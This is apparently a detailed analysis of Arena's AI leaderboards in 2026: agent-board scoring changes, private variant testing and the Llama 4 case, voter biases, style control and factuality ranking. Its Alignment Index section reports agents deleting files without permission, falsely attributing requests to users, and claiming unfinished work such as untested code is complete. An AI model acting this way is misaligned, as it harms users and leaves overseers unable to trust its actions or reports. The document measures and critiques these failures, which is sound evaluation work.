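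For example, suppose two models work for 20 turns each. One needs a single correction and fails to make it, while the other needs eight and makes six. The old method would score them at 0% and 75%, even though the user had no complaint about 19 of the first model's turns and only 12 of the second's. The new version judges every turn that Arena can assess, and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the model resolves at once. Arena said that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections than others, so the change probably helped them.

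The bash score changed on 12 October, the Monday of week 42, and became "Bash Reliability". Here are three imaginary models that each run 100 commands:

| Model | Failed commands | Old score: average calls to recover | New score: failures per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No score | 0% |
| B | 20, each followed by a command that works | 1 | 20% |
| C | 3 in a row, then a command that works | 3 | 3% |

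Lower is better on both measures. Under the old score, model B looks best although it fails most often, and model A gets no credit for its perfect record because it has no errors to recover from. The new score puts A first, C second and B last.

The old score also counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even if the command had little to do with the error. A model could fail to install a program, then list the files in a folder and get credit for recovering.

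Arena also changed how it detects errors. Its old rules sometimes flagged searches that correctly found nothing and tests working as they should. They also missed errors inside chains of commands, where the computer normally reports only whether the last command worked. Arena now uses a language model to determine, from each command's purpose and outcome, whether the agent caused a failure. This should be more accurate, though the model can make mistakes, and outsiders will find its results harder to reproduce than those of a fixed rule.

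Arena said many models' scores shifted. The two signals made up two fifths of the overall score, or half if Arena had already dropped the signal for invented tools. The new definitions may therefore explain why a model rose or fell on the agent board between September and week 42.

Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still gives two definitions of Bash Reliability. One is a count of failures that the agent caused, and the other is the number of retries after a failure. The changelog shows that counting retries was the old method.

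### Who led around week 42

The August standings were close to the top of the price range as well as the performance range. On 13 August, when the board covered 49 models and nearly 1.8 million sessions, Arena (2026) listed these among the models that offered the best results for their cost:

| Model | Net improvement over the average model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
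| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | +9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | +7.73% | $0.74 |

The best model overall is always on such a list, so Opus 5 at high was apparently first. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both did much better here than in chat, which fits the earlier suggestion that training for agent work does little to make a model more popular with chat users.

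Anthropic also led the agent board in mid-November, according to IT Home's week 46 digest. It probably led in week 42 too, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had joined the board on 8 September and could have led for a while.

Arena's November results give a rough idea of how the models on the board in week 42 compare. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 models on the agent sessions that involved coding. The table includes only models and settings that Arena had recorded adding to the agent board by 18 October.

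| Model | Joined agent board | Coding Index, 22 November | Text board, week 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 2 October | 1,329 | Outside top ten |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 27 September | 1,315 | 2nd |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 8 September | 1,279 | Outside top ten |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 5 September | 1,263 | 6th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 2 October | 1,241 | Outside top ten |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 30 September | 1,229 or less | 1st |

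If the order was similar in October, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 led the agent board for coding in week 42, and Argon was behind at least five models that it beat in chat. This is an estimate because the index covers only coding and gives most weight to recent sessions.

Kimi K3 Max, on the agent board since July, was also outside the top 15 on the Coding Index. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 24th, three places behind Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. On the overall agent board, Qwen4 Max debuted in 18th place that week, according to IT Home. Kimi's tenth place in the coding category in October came from votes on chat answers, which are a poor guide to how a model handles a long programming job.

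### The Agent Arena Index

On 18 November Arena replaced the board's percentages with the Agent Arena Index, saying it wanted clearer scores and more useful benchmarks. The index weights four signals equally: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise against complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability. The index no longer counts invented tools. Arena had said in June that it would retire signals that lost their relevance, so perhaps leading models now invent tools too rarely for this signal to distinguish them.

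The new scores are easier to misread because they have four digits, like the scores on the text board, but aren't based on battles. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index with 1,487, which was 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at max. On the text board, a lead of that size would mean that voters preferred Fable 5.2 about 65% of the time, but the agent index lead can't be converted to a preference rate this way because Arena doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model there. IT Home was still describing the agent board as a set of percentages five days after the change.

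Most of Fable 5.2's lead in coding came from signals other than task completion. It scored 1,338 on task completion, behind Sonnet 5.5 at max with 1,346 and just ahead of Opus 5.5 at max with 1,334. If the Coding Index is also a plain average of the four signals, Fable 5.2 averages about 1,537 on the other three, and Opus 5.5 about 1,395. Users seem to confirm success about as often with Fable 5.2 as with Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 does better on some mix of praise, corrections and commands.

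That advantage is expensive. These are the median costs and times for one coding task:

| Model | Coding Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,487 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,380 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), preliminary | 1,327 | $4.55 | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,315 | $4.71 | 9 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,291 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |
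| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 | 6.5 minutes |

Fable 5.2 costs nearly four times as much per task as Opus 5.5 at the same reasoning setting. For most coding jobs, Opus 5.5 at the high setting looks like the more sensible Claude model, because it costs a seventh as much as Fable 5.2 and finishes in under ten minutes.

Argon ranked eleventh on the overall index but outside the top 15 in coding, so it probably does better at other kinds of work. Its low coding rank is partly due to newer models. At least six of the top 15 in coding reached Arena after week 42, including Google's own Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

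### What the Alignment Index measures

The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October, ranks agents by how often they misbehave in ways their users may not notice. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of safety and alignment, meaning how well a model acts in line with what people intend. It counts three kinds of failure in real Agent Mode sessions:

| Failure | Definition | An invented example |
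|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | The agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions | The user asks for a tidier folder and the agent deletes old files |
| False attribution | The agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts | The agent writes "as you asked" about a change nobody requested |
| Deceptive completion | The agent claims that an unfinished task is complete | The agent reports that all tests pass without having run them |

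An evaluator can check each of these against the record of the session. For deceptive completion, the evaluator can compare the agent's claim with the commands it ran and the files it wrote. For false attribution, the user's earlier messages show what the user asked for. Unauthorized actions are harder to check because people rarely spell out what an agent may do, so someone has to judge what the request implied.

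The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It found that newer generations do better than older ones, but even frontier models still delete files without permission and claim to have made checks they never made.

A model does not seem to need to do well in chat to get a high score. Opus 5.5 was second on the text board in week 42, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 were outside the top ten. Argon had joined the agent board only eight days before the launch, so Arena's not singling it out is not much evidence against it.

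The improvement across generations may partly reflect greater ability. A model that finishes its task cannot falsely claim that it did, so a more capable model would score better on deceptive completion even if it were no more honest. To separate ability from honesty, an evaluator would have to look only at tasks the agent failed to finish and measure how often it admitted this. That comparison would have the same flaw as the old bash score, because strong models fail on harder tasks.

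### How far to trust it

Ninety thousand sessions are too many for people to read closely, so a language model almost certainly does most of the judging, as it does for Bash Reliability. The index's reliability then depends mainly on how often that model is wrong.

Even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 sessions. If the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, it reports about 20 failures, half of them false. For a second agent that misbehaves half as often, it would report about 15, only a quarter fewer.

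The judge may also favour some models. Arena found in research published on 30 September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If one of the ranked models, or a close relative, judged the sessions, it might be more lenient towards its own family. The bias could be smaller here than in a choice between two answers, because the judge has to compare a specific claim with a record. The only way to know would be to compare a sample of its decisions with those of human readers.

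*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of real coding sessions, is a careful example of this approach. Its researchers built and validated a language model judge with a written rubric for each behaviour. The judge marked whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it involved blatant and persistent misbehaviour, evidence of malicious intent, or serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms in the severe cases.

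Severity matters for Arena's index too, because a plain count of unauthorized actions would weight deleting a user's only copy of a project the same as creating an unwanted extra file.

Sample size is another limit, with an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model fails in 1% of them, the margin of error is about ±0.3 percentage points, so the model would be statistically tied with one that fails in 0.7%. The newest models probably had fewer sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, which Arena named first among the high scorers, had joined the agent board only six days before the launch.

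Arena announced the index together with a $200 million funding round that valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so an outside check of the judge would be more credible than Arena's own.

Despite these doubts, the index covers something that Arena's other rankings mostly miss, because voters and Agent Mode users can reward a false claim if they believe it. Voters' general preference for agreeable answers may make this worse. The risk has also grown since week 42. On 27 October, Arena began letting users connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services to Agent Mode, so an agent that oversteps its instructions can now do so in someone's email.

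## Private testing before release and the Llama 4 case

Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames and publish a score for only the one they release. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result, though probably by less than 10 points for Gemini 4 Argon in week 42. The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 involved a much larger gap, because Meta advertised the score of a model it did not release.

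### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for chat. The version people could download was not yet on the leaderboard.

Users were confused because the model they tried did not seem better than others that ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the affair. Arena then tested the released version as well:

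| Version | Arena score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, tuned for chat | 1417 | 2nd |
| Released for download | about 1270 | 32nd |

With a gap of nearly 150 points, voters should prefer the experimental version about 70% of the time.

Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Arena also promised to update its rules, and released the results of more than 2,000 battles so that the public could see what voters had liked. Its statement appears under 8 April in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* (Willison, 2025), a page by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

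Arena was partly to blame. It wrote later that month that it had always published results only for publicly available models, and by that standard it should not have published a score for the experimental Maverick.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The Llama 4 tests also became the main example in a broader criticism of Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, which they disclosed in the paper.

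"The Leaderboard Illusion" counts private tests using about 5,800 battles that its researchers collected between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models who had made them, attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. Arena's separate image ranking had another 16 from Meta, bringing the company's total to 43.

These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so the comparison may make Meta look more unusual than it was. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the website of NeurIPS, the AI conference that accepted the paper, attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

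Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had done for many other developers. On 27 April 2025, Arena reported more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how Arena's data was divided, based on each developer's share of battles:

| Type of model | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% |
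| Open-weight (83 models) | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source (41 models) | 8.9% |

OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Large developers had more models on the site, and Arena also showed some of their models much more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, and said the paper had implied only 8.8%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of these models. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives the leading developers more data to learn from.

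The researchers also found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public list of retired models had only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of models in the other two groups. Their four-model simulation showed that retiring one model while users' questions were changing could change how the others ranked. The effect is probably much smaller on the real site, where hundreds of models have faced many different opponents.

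### Why the best of several scores too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model. Each variant's score is its true value plus a random error that averages zero. The developer publishes the highest score, and the highest of ten errors is almost always positive, because the chance that all ten are negative is 1 in 1,024.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected inflation is:

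inflation = standard error × c(N)

Here c(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants it is 1.54, so a standard error of 5 points inflates the score by 7.7 points. A standard error is about half the margin of error, so 5 points means a margin of about ±10, close to Argon's ±9 in week 42.

| Variants tested | c(N) | Inflation with about 4,800 votes each (standard error 5) | Inflation with 1,000 votes each (standard error 11) |
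|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The number of votes matters more than the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 50 raises the inflation by less than half, while cutting the votes from 4,800 to 1,000 more than doubles it.

Luck of this kind explains very little of the Llama 4 gap. Even with 27 variants and only 1,000 votes each, it would add about 22 points, but the two versions of Maverick were nearly 150 points apart. Voters preferred the experimental version, so the main problem was that Meta released a different one.

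Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena itself in March 2025 by submitting the same small Cohere model twice, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores were consistent because their confidence intervals overlapped.

Both sides are right about this test. The 17-point gap had a margin of error of about ±30 points, so the two scores were statistically tied. But a developer that could publish only the 1069 score would still have gained four places by chance.

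The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error of about ±34, so voters probably preferred the second variant.

### Luck or a better model

The largest numerical disagreement was over a simulation. Singh and colleagues modelled a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and measured how the best score rose as the developer tested more of them. The gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text of their paper, but still about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box.

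Arena argued in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Under the formula above, a 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a typical spread of about 27 points between variants, while a 100-point gain from 10 implies about 65. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two variants makes a spread of 27 points plausible for variants with different training, but one pair is little evidence.

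Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real voting data, and found that luck alone inflated the score by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives about 14, so Arena's figure is credible.

In its simulation, Arena counted only random error, while Singh and colleagues also included real differences between the variants. Arena argues that finding the variant people like best is part of what a benchmark is for.

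For someone choosing a model, Arena has the better argument if the developer releases the same variant it tested, because the score then describes a model that person can use. The objection is stronger for competing developers, since a company that can test 27 variants is more likely to find one that voters like than a company that tests one, even if its models are no better on average.

### How quickly fresh votes remove the bias

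Arena's other main argument is that luck disappears as new votes come in. Voters after the release don't know which variant was lucky during testing, so their votes have no upward bias. If Arena keeps the test votes and gives all votes equal weight, the remaining inflation is roughly:

remaining inflation = initial inflation × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

In Arena's own example, 3,000 test votes inflate a model's score by 11 points. The inflation falls to 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 after 27,000. The argument is correct in the long run, but the inflation is largest in a model's first weeks, when its rank gets the most publicity.

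In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark such scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In the example, 2,000 fresh votes would still leave 6.6 of the 11 points. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that a developer first tested anonymously, even if there was only one variant. But the rule requires only "enough" fresh votes, with no number specified.

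Arena could remove the inflation completely by discarding the test votes. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards other than text, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The changelog gives no reason, but the recalculation shows Arena can restart a score from a chosen date.

### Training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data, because those who run their own models can record every prompt Arena sends them. When Cohere increased its variants on the site from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

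Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 single-question conversations and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena was already filtering out some duplicate prompts, which would have limited this advantage.

To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the winners.

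| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain often quoted from the paper. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. This suggests the model learned to answer the kind of prompts used on Arena without becoming more knowledgeable.

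Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed test and an AI judge, so it could not show a 112% gain on Arena. That is correct, although the researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. If human voters had judged as GPT-4o did, the change from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 Arena points. A leading developer almost certainly could not gain that much, because its models have already had extensive training on chat. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a weak model with this kind of prompt, but it does not reliably show how large the effect would be at the top of the leaderboard.

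### What the rules allow now

Singh and colleagues called the private testing policy "unstated", and Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) did cover unreleased models, but Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants. The mid-2025 revision, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes that statement. So the testing was public knowledge, but it was much less clear that developers were allowed to test many variants at once.

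Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if Arena had room, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This counts against the claim of favouritism, though some of Cohere's tests were the researchers' own experiments.

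The paper made five recommendations, and Arena's policy in October 2026 met only some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | No. Developers receive results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only "our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
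| Choose models for battles more fairly | Partly. Chances are "typically uniform", with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Yes, since 15 June 2025 |

Arena has done more to address the specific problem in the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

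The policy became stricter in other ways during 2026. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model. The October version no longer includes this provision. It also requires a model to be available worldwide, so a limited regional release would no longer qualify.

The criticism has continued since these changes. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper from October 2026, repeats the finding that some developers tested many variants and published only the best. Arena's rules still allow this, but the evidence for how often it happens dates from early 2025.

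### Gemini 4 Argon in week 42

Artificial Analysis noted that only selected users had access to Argon when Arena listed it, so only the early-release rule fits. That rule requires the developer to promise publicly to meet the two-week deadline and to let Arena's users chat with the model directly. Kavukcuoglu's announcement, as described, gives no deadline, so Google presumably made a more specific promise elsewhere.

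Argon's score should have been preliminary on 12 October, the first day of week 42, because Google did not release the model generally until the next day. It is less certain that the score was still preliminary at the end of the week. Argon had then been public for six days and had probably collected between 1,200 and 3,400 votes in that time, a range that includes Arena's old threshold of 2,000. The lower figure assumes a steady pace since the listing, and the upper one uses the faster pace of the following month.

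The news reports don't settle the question, because neither 杨 nor IT Home mentioned the score's status.

Google has tested other models under codenames. Its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ran on Arena as "nano-banana". In December 2025, TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* reported two more, Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, as possible versions of Gemini 3. Google probably tested Argon this way too, perhaps in several variants, but neither Google nor Arena has published a codename or a number of variants for it.

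If Google tested ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would come out about 17 points too high. Those votes would be only about a fifth of Argon's 4,892 votes in week 42, so the inflation would have fallen to 3 or 4 points. Even if all of Argon's votes had come from testing, the inflation would be about 7 points.

Argon's 18-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 would then shrink to between 11 and 15 points, with a margin of error of ±12 points. Argon would still be the more likely leader, but with less certainty. Anthropic may also have tested several variants of Opus 5.5, which would partly cancel the effect.

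The votes cast after week 42 are better evidence than these assumptions, and they put Argon at about 1519, roughly 13 points ahead of Opus 5.5. The 6-point drop is about what ten variants could produce, but it is also well within ordinary error. It is far smaller than the gap between the two Mavericks, so there is no sign that Google replaced a chat-tuned test version with a very different model.

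### Who pays Arena

Arena now has a financial interest in the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that shows AI developers and other businesses how models perform with real users. On 29 June 2026 it reported an annualized run rate of $100 million, reached in eight months. This figure projects recent revenue of about $8.3 million a month over a full year.

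Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. Developers therefore have good reason to pay Arena for information that could raise their models' ranks.

Arena responds that it is neutral. In June 2025, LMArena promised to evaluate all models the same way and let the community's votes decide. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, the company also has a commercial reason to keep that promise. The paid service uses the same voting system as the public rankings, so it would be worthless to customers who stopped trusting the rankings.

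This is a good argument against open favouritism, such as changing a customer's score, because Arena's published code and votes would make that risky. It is weaker against help that outsiders can't see. A paying developer could learn more about what voters like, adjust its next model and get a higher score without anyone breaking a rule. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* warns that developers have a growing incentive to tune unreleased models for Arena's votes.

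Outsiders can't check how much private testing each customer gets. In 2024, LMSYS promised to release data from models that never reached the leaderboard, with the models labelled "anonymous", but Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets left out private battles. The current policy doesn't explain how Arena divides its limited testing capacity, or whether paying customers get more of it.

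There is no evidence that any company has bought a better rank. Both the Llama 4 case and the data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* date from before Arena began selling evaluations. Arena could answer much of the remaining suspicion by publishing, with each new score, how many variants the developer tested and how many of the votes came after the release.

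## What voters reward and whether votes can be manipulated

Even if Arena treats every developer alike, the quality of its rankings depends on the votes. Voters generally reward accuracy, but they also like long answers and miss some errors. Arena corrects for part of this. In simulations, a few hundred false votes could change the order of closely ranked models, though Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the rankings.

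### The case for votes

Arena's prompts are new and have no answer key that could leak. Voters can also judge qualities that fixed tests measure poorly, such as whether an explanation is clear.

Voters' choices between two answers also stay consistent over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters became harder to please. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. This supports Arena's practice of combining old and new votes, although the data end two years before week 42.

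Rising standards among voters may still shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose Arena counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, there are no other ties, and a model wins 60% of the remaining votes. Its lead would fall from 59 points to 54 if the share of voters rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The researchers behind *Chatbot Arena* compared the crowd's votes with those of experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts online. This is how often the judges agreed:

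| GPT-4 Turbo against | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than both opponents, so two judges would often agree by chance. The crowd preferred it to Llama 2 in 81% of battles, and the first expert in 89%. Ignoring ties, two judges who voted at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time. The crowd and the first expert agreed slightly less often than that. The crowd's other three agreement rates were 5 to 12 points above chance.

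The crowd picked the right winner overall, but by too small a margin. Its 81% preference corresponds to a lead of about 250 Arena points, compared with 330 to 370 for the experts' figures on the same match. The researchers attributed the crowd's extra disagreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

Newer figures for code are better. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a study of a separate voting site where people can run the code that models write, had two experienced programmers rejudge 470 of the site's comparisons. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61 and 0.72 with the original votes and 0.67 between the programmers. The voters therefore did about as well as the programmers, probably because they could see whether the code worked. But both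 studies are older than the models that led in October 2026, and nearly equal models are harder for anyone to judge.

### Length, layout and tone

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what voters reward in 128,317 English-language battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025. An AI judge scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how accuracy and style each affected the vote, with the other features held equal:

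| First answer compared with second | How often an average voter picks the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Voters clearly penalize bad answers. But when both answers are fairly accurate, as they often are near the top of the leaderboard, extra length can influence votes more than the remaining errors do. A 60% preference in head-to-head votes corresponds to a lead of about 70 Arena points, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in week 42.

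The accuracy figures depend on the AI judge. A second judge put 81% of answers in the same broad accuracy band (low, middling or high) as the first, so errors in judging may make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Longer answers may also contain more of what the user wanted, so voters who choose them may not be rewarding length alone.

Users' tastes differ a lot. About 42% prefer an answer without a table, 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. An estimated 16% give no weight to accuracy as the judge measured it. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated users choosing among ten models, 53% of users had a different best model from the average user. The top model on Arena is therefore only a good first guess at the best model for one person.

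The evidence on cheerful answers is mixed. Arena found in 2025 that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a model to make fun of them. Fradkin and colleagues found almost no benefit from a positive tone after allowing for accuracy, length and layout. They did not separate positive from very positive answers, but their result suggests that cheerful answers win partly because of those other factors.

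Two other studies support the concern about style. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models can rank higher on Arena by using the lists, links, bold text and emoji that people like.

### How style control works

Arena's main remedy, style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit, as the correction for direct chats does:

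log-odds that A wins = (score gap × ln 10 / 400) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The four z values compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each starts from a ratio, which Arena then rescales so that the four effects are comparable:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A 20-token difference matters more between short answers than between long ones. The ratio is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. The fit estimates the c values from the votes. If voters tend to pick the longer answer regardless of which model wrote it, the length term accounts for that tendency.

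LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method and found that length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with about 0.03 or less for lists, headers and bold text. If the rescaling is in standard deviations, 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equal opponent.

The correction moved some models a long way in August 2024:

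| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

When Arena corrected for style, the leader stayed the same, but two small models fell sharply. In 2025 Arena tried correcting for emoji and tone as well. Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

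Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS warned that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. If voters prefer the longer answer because its reasoning is better, the correction removes some credit the model deserves.

None of the correction's four terms measures whether an answer is true or whether it agrees with the user, so the correction doesn't adjust for a false statement in plain, concise prose. On Arena the person who asks the question also judges the answer, so a model that accepts a user's mistaken belief may beat one that corrects it. A correction for cheerfulness wouldn't remove this advantage either, because a model can agree in a neutral tone. This bias is plausible, but the studies above did not measure its size on Arena.

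### Checking the facts

Arena added a more direct check on 14 July 2026, a factuality ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of what the models said. AI agents pick out claims that they can check on the web, search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then compares the averages for the two answers:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(average for A − average for B) / T))

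The result is 0.5 when both answers are equally truthful and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. T is a constant that sets how quickly this happens. Arena then chooses the scores that best fit both kinds of result:

total misfit = 0.75 × misfit to human votes + 0.25 × misfit to factuality results

An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model could therefore do well on factuality by saying very little, but it would lose human votes, which count three times as much. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank on factuality alone.

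For the launch, Arena checked more than 2 million claims. Answers on the text board contained about five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, so the share is likely lower.

Arena found only a weak link between popularity and factuality. As it gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. These changes suggest that OpenAI is missing from the text top ten partly because of what voters notice.

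The factuality ranking may have a different leader, but this is less clear. *Chatbot Arena Launches Factuality Leaderboard with Claude Opus 5 Taking Top Spot*, an AI-written summary, reports that Opus 5 at max came first. If that is correct, the difference is large, because the model was outside the standard top ten in early September.

The July findings are also too old to show how Gemini 4 Argon would do. Claude Opus 5.5 would need to lead Argon by roughly 54 points on factuality, which means winning 58% of the factuality comparisons, to cancel Argon's 18-point lead in week 42. Earlier Gemini models tended to lose ground, but Argon's low rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience suggests it might do better. Factuality was an optional setting when Arena launched it, and IT Home's tables don't show it.

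### Votes cast by a model

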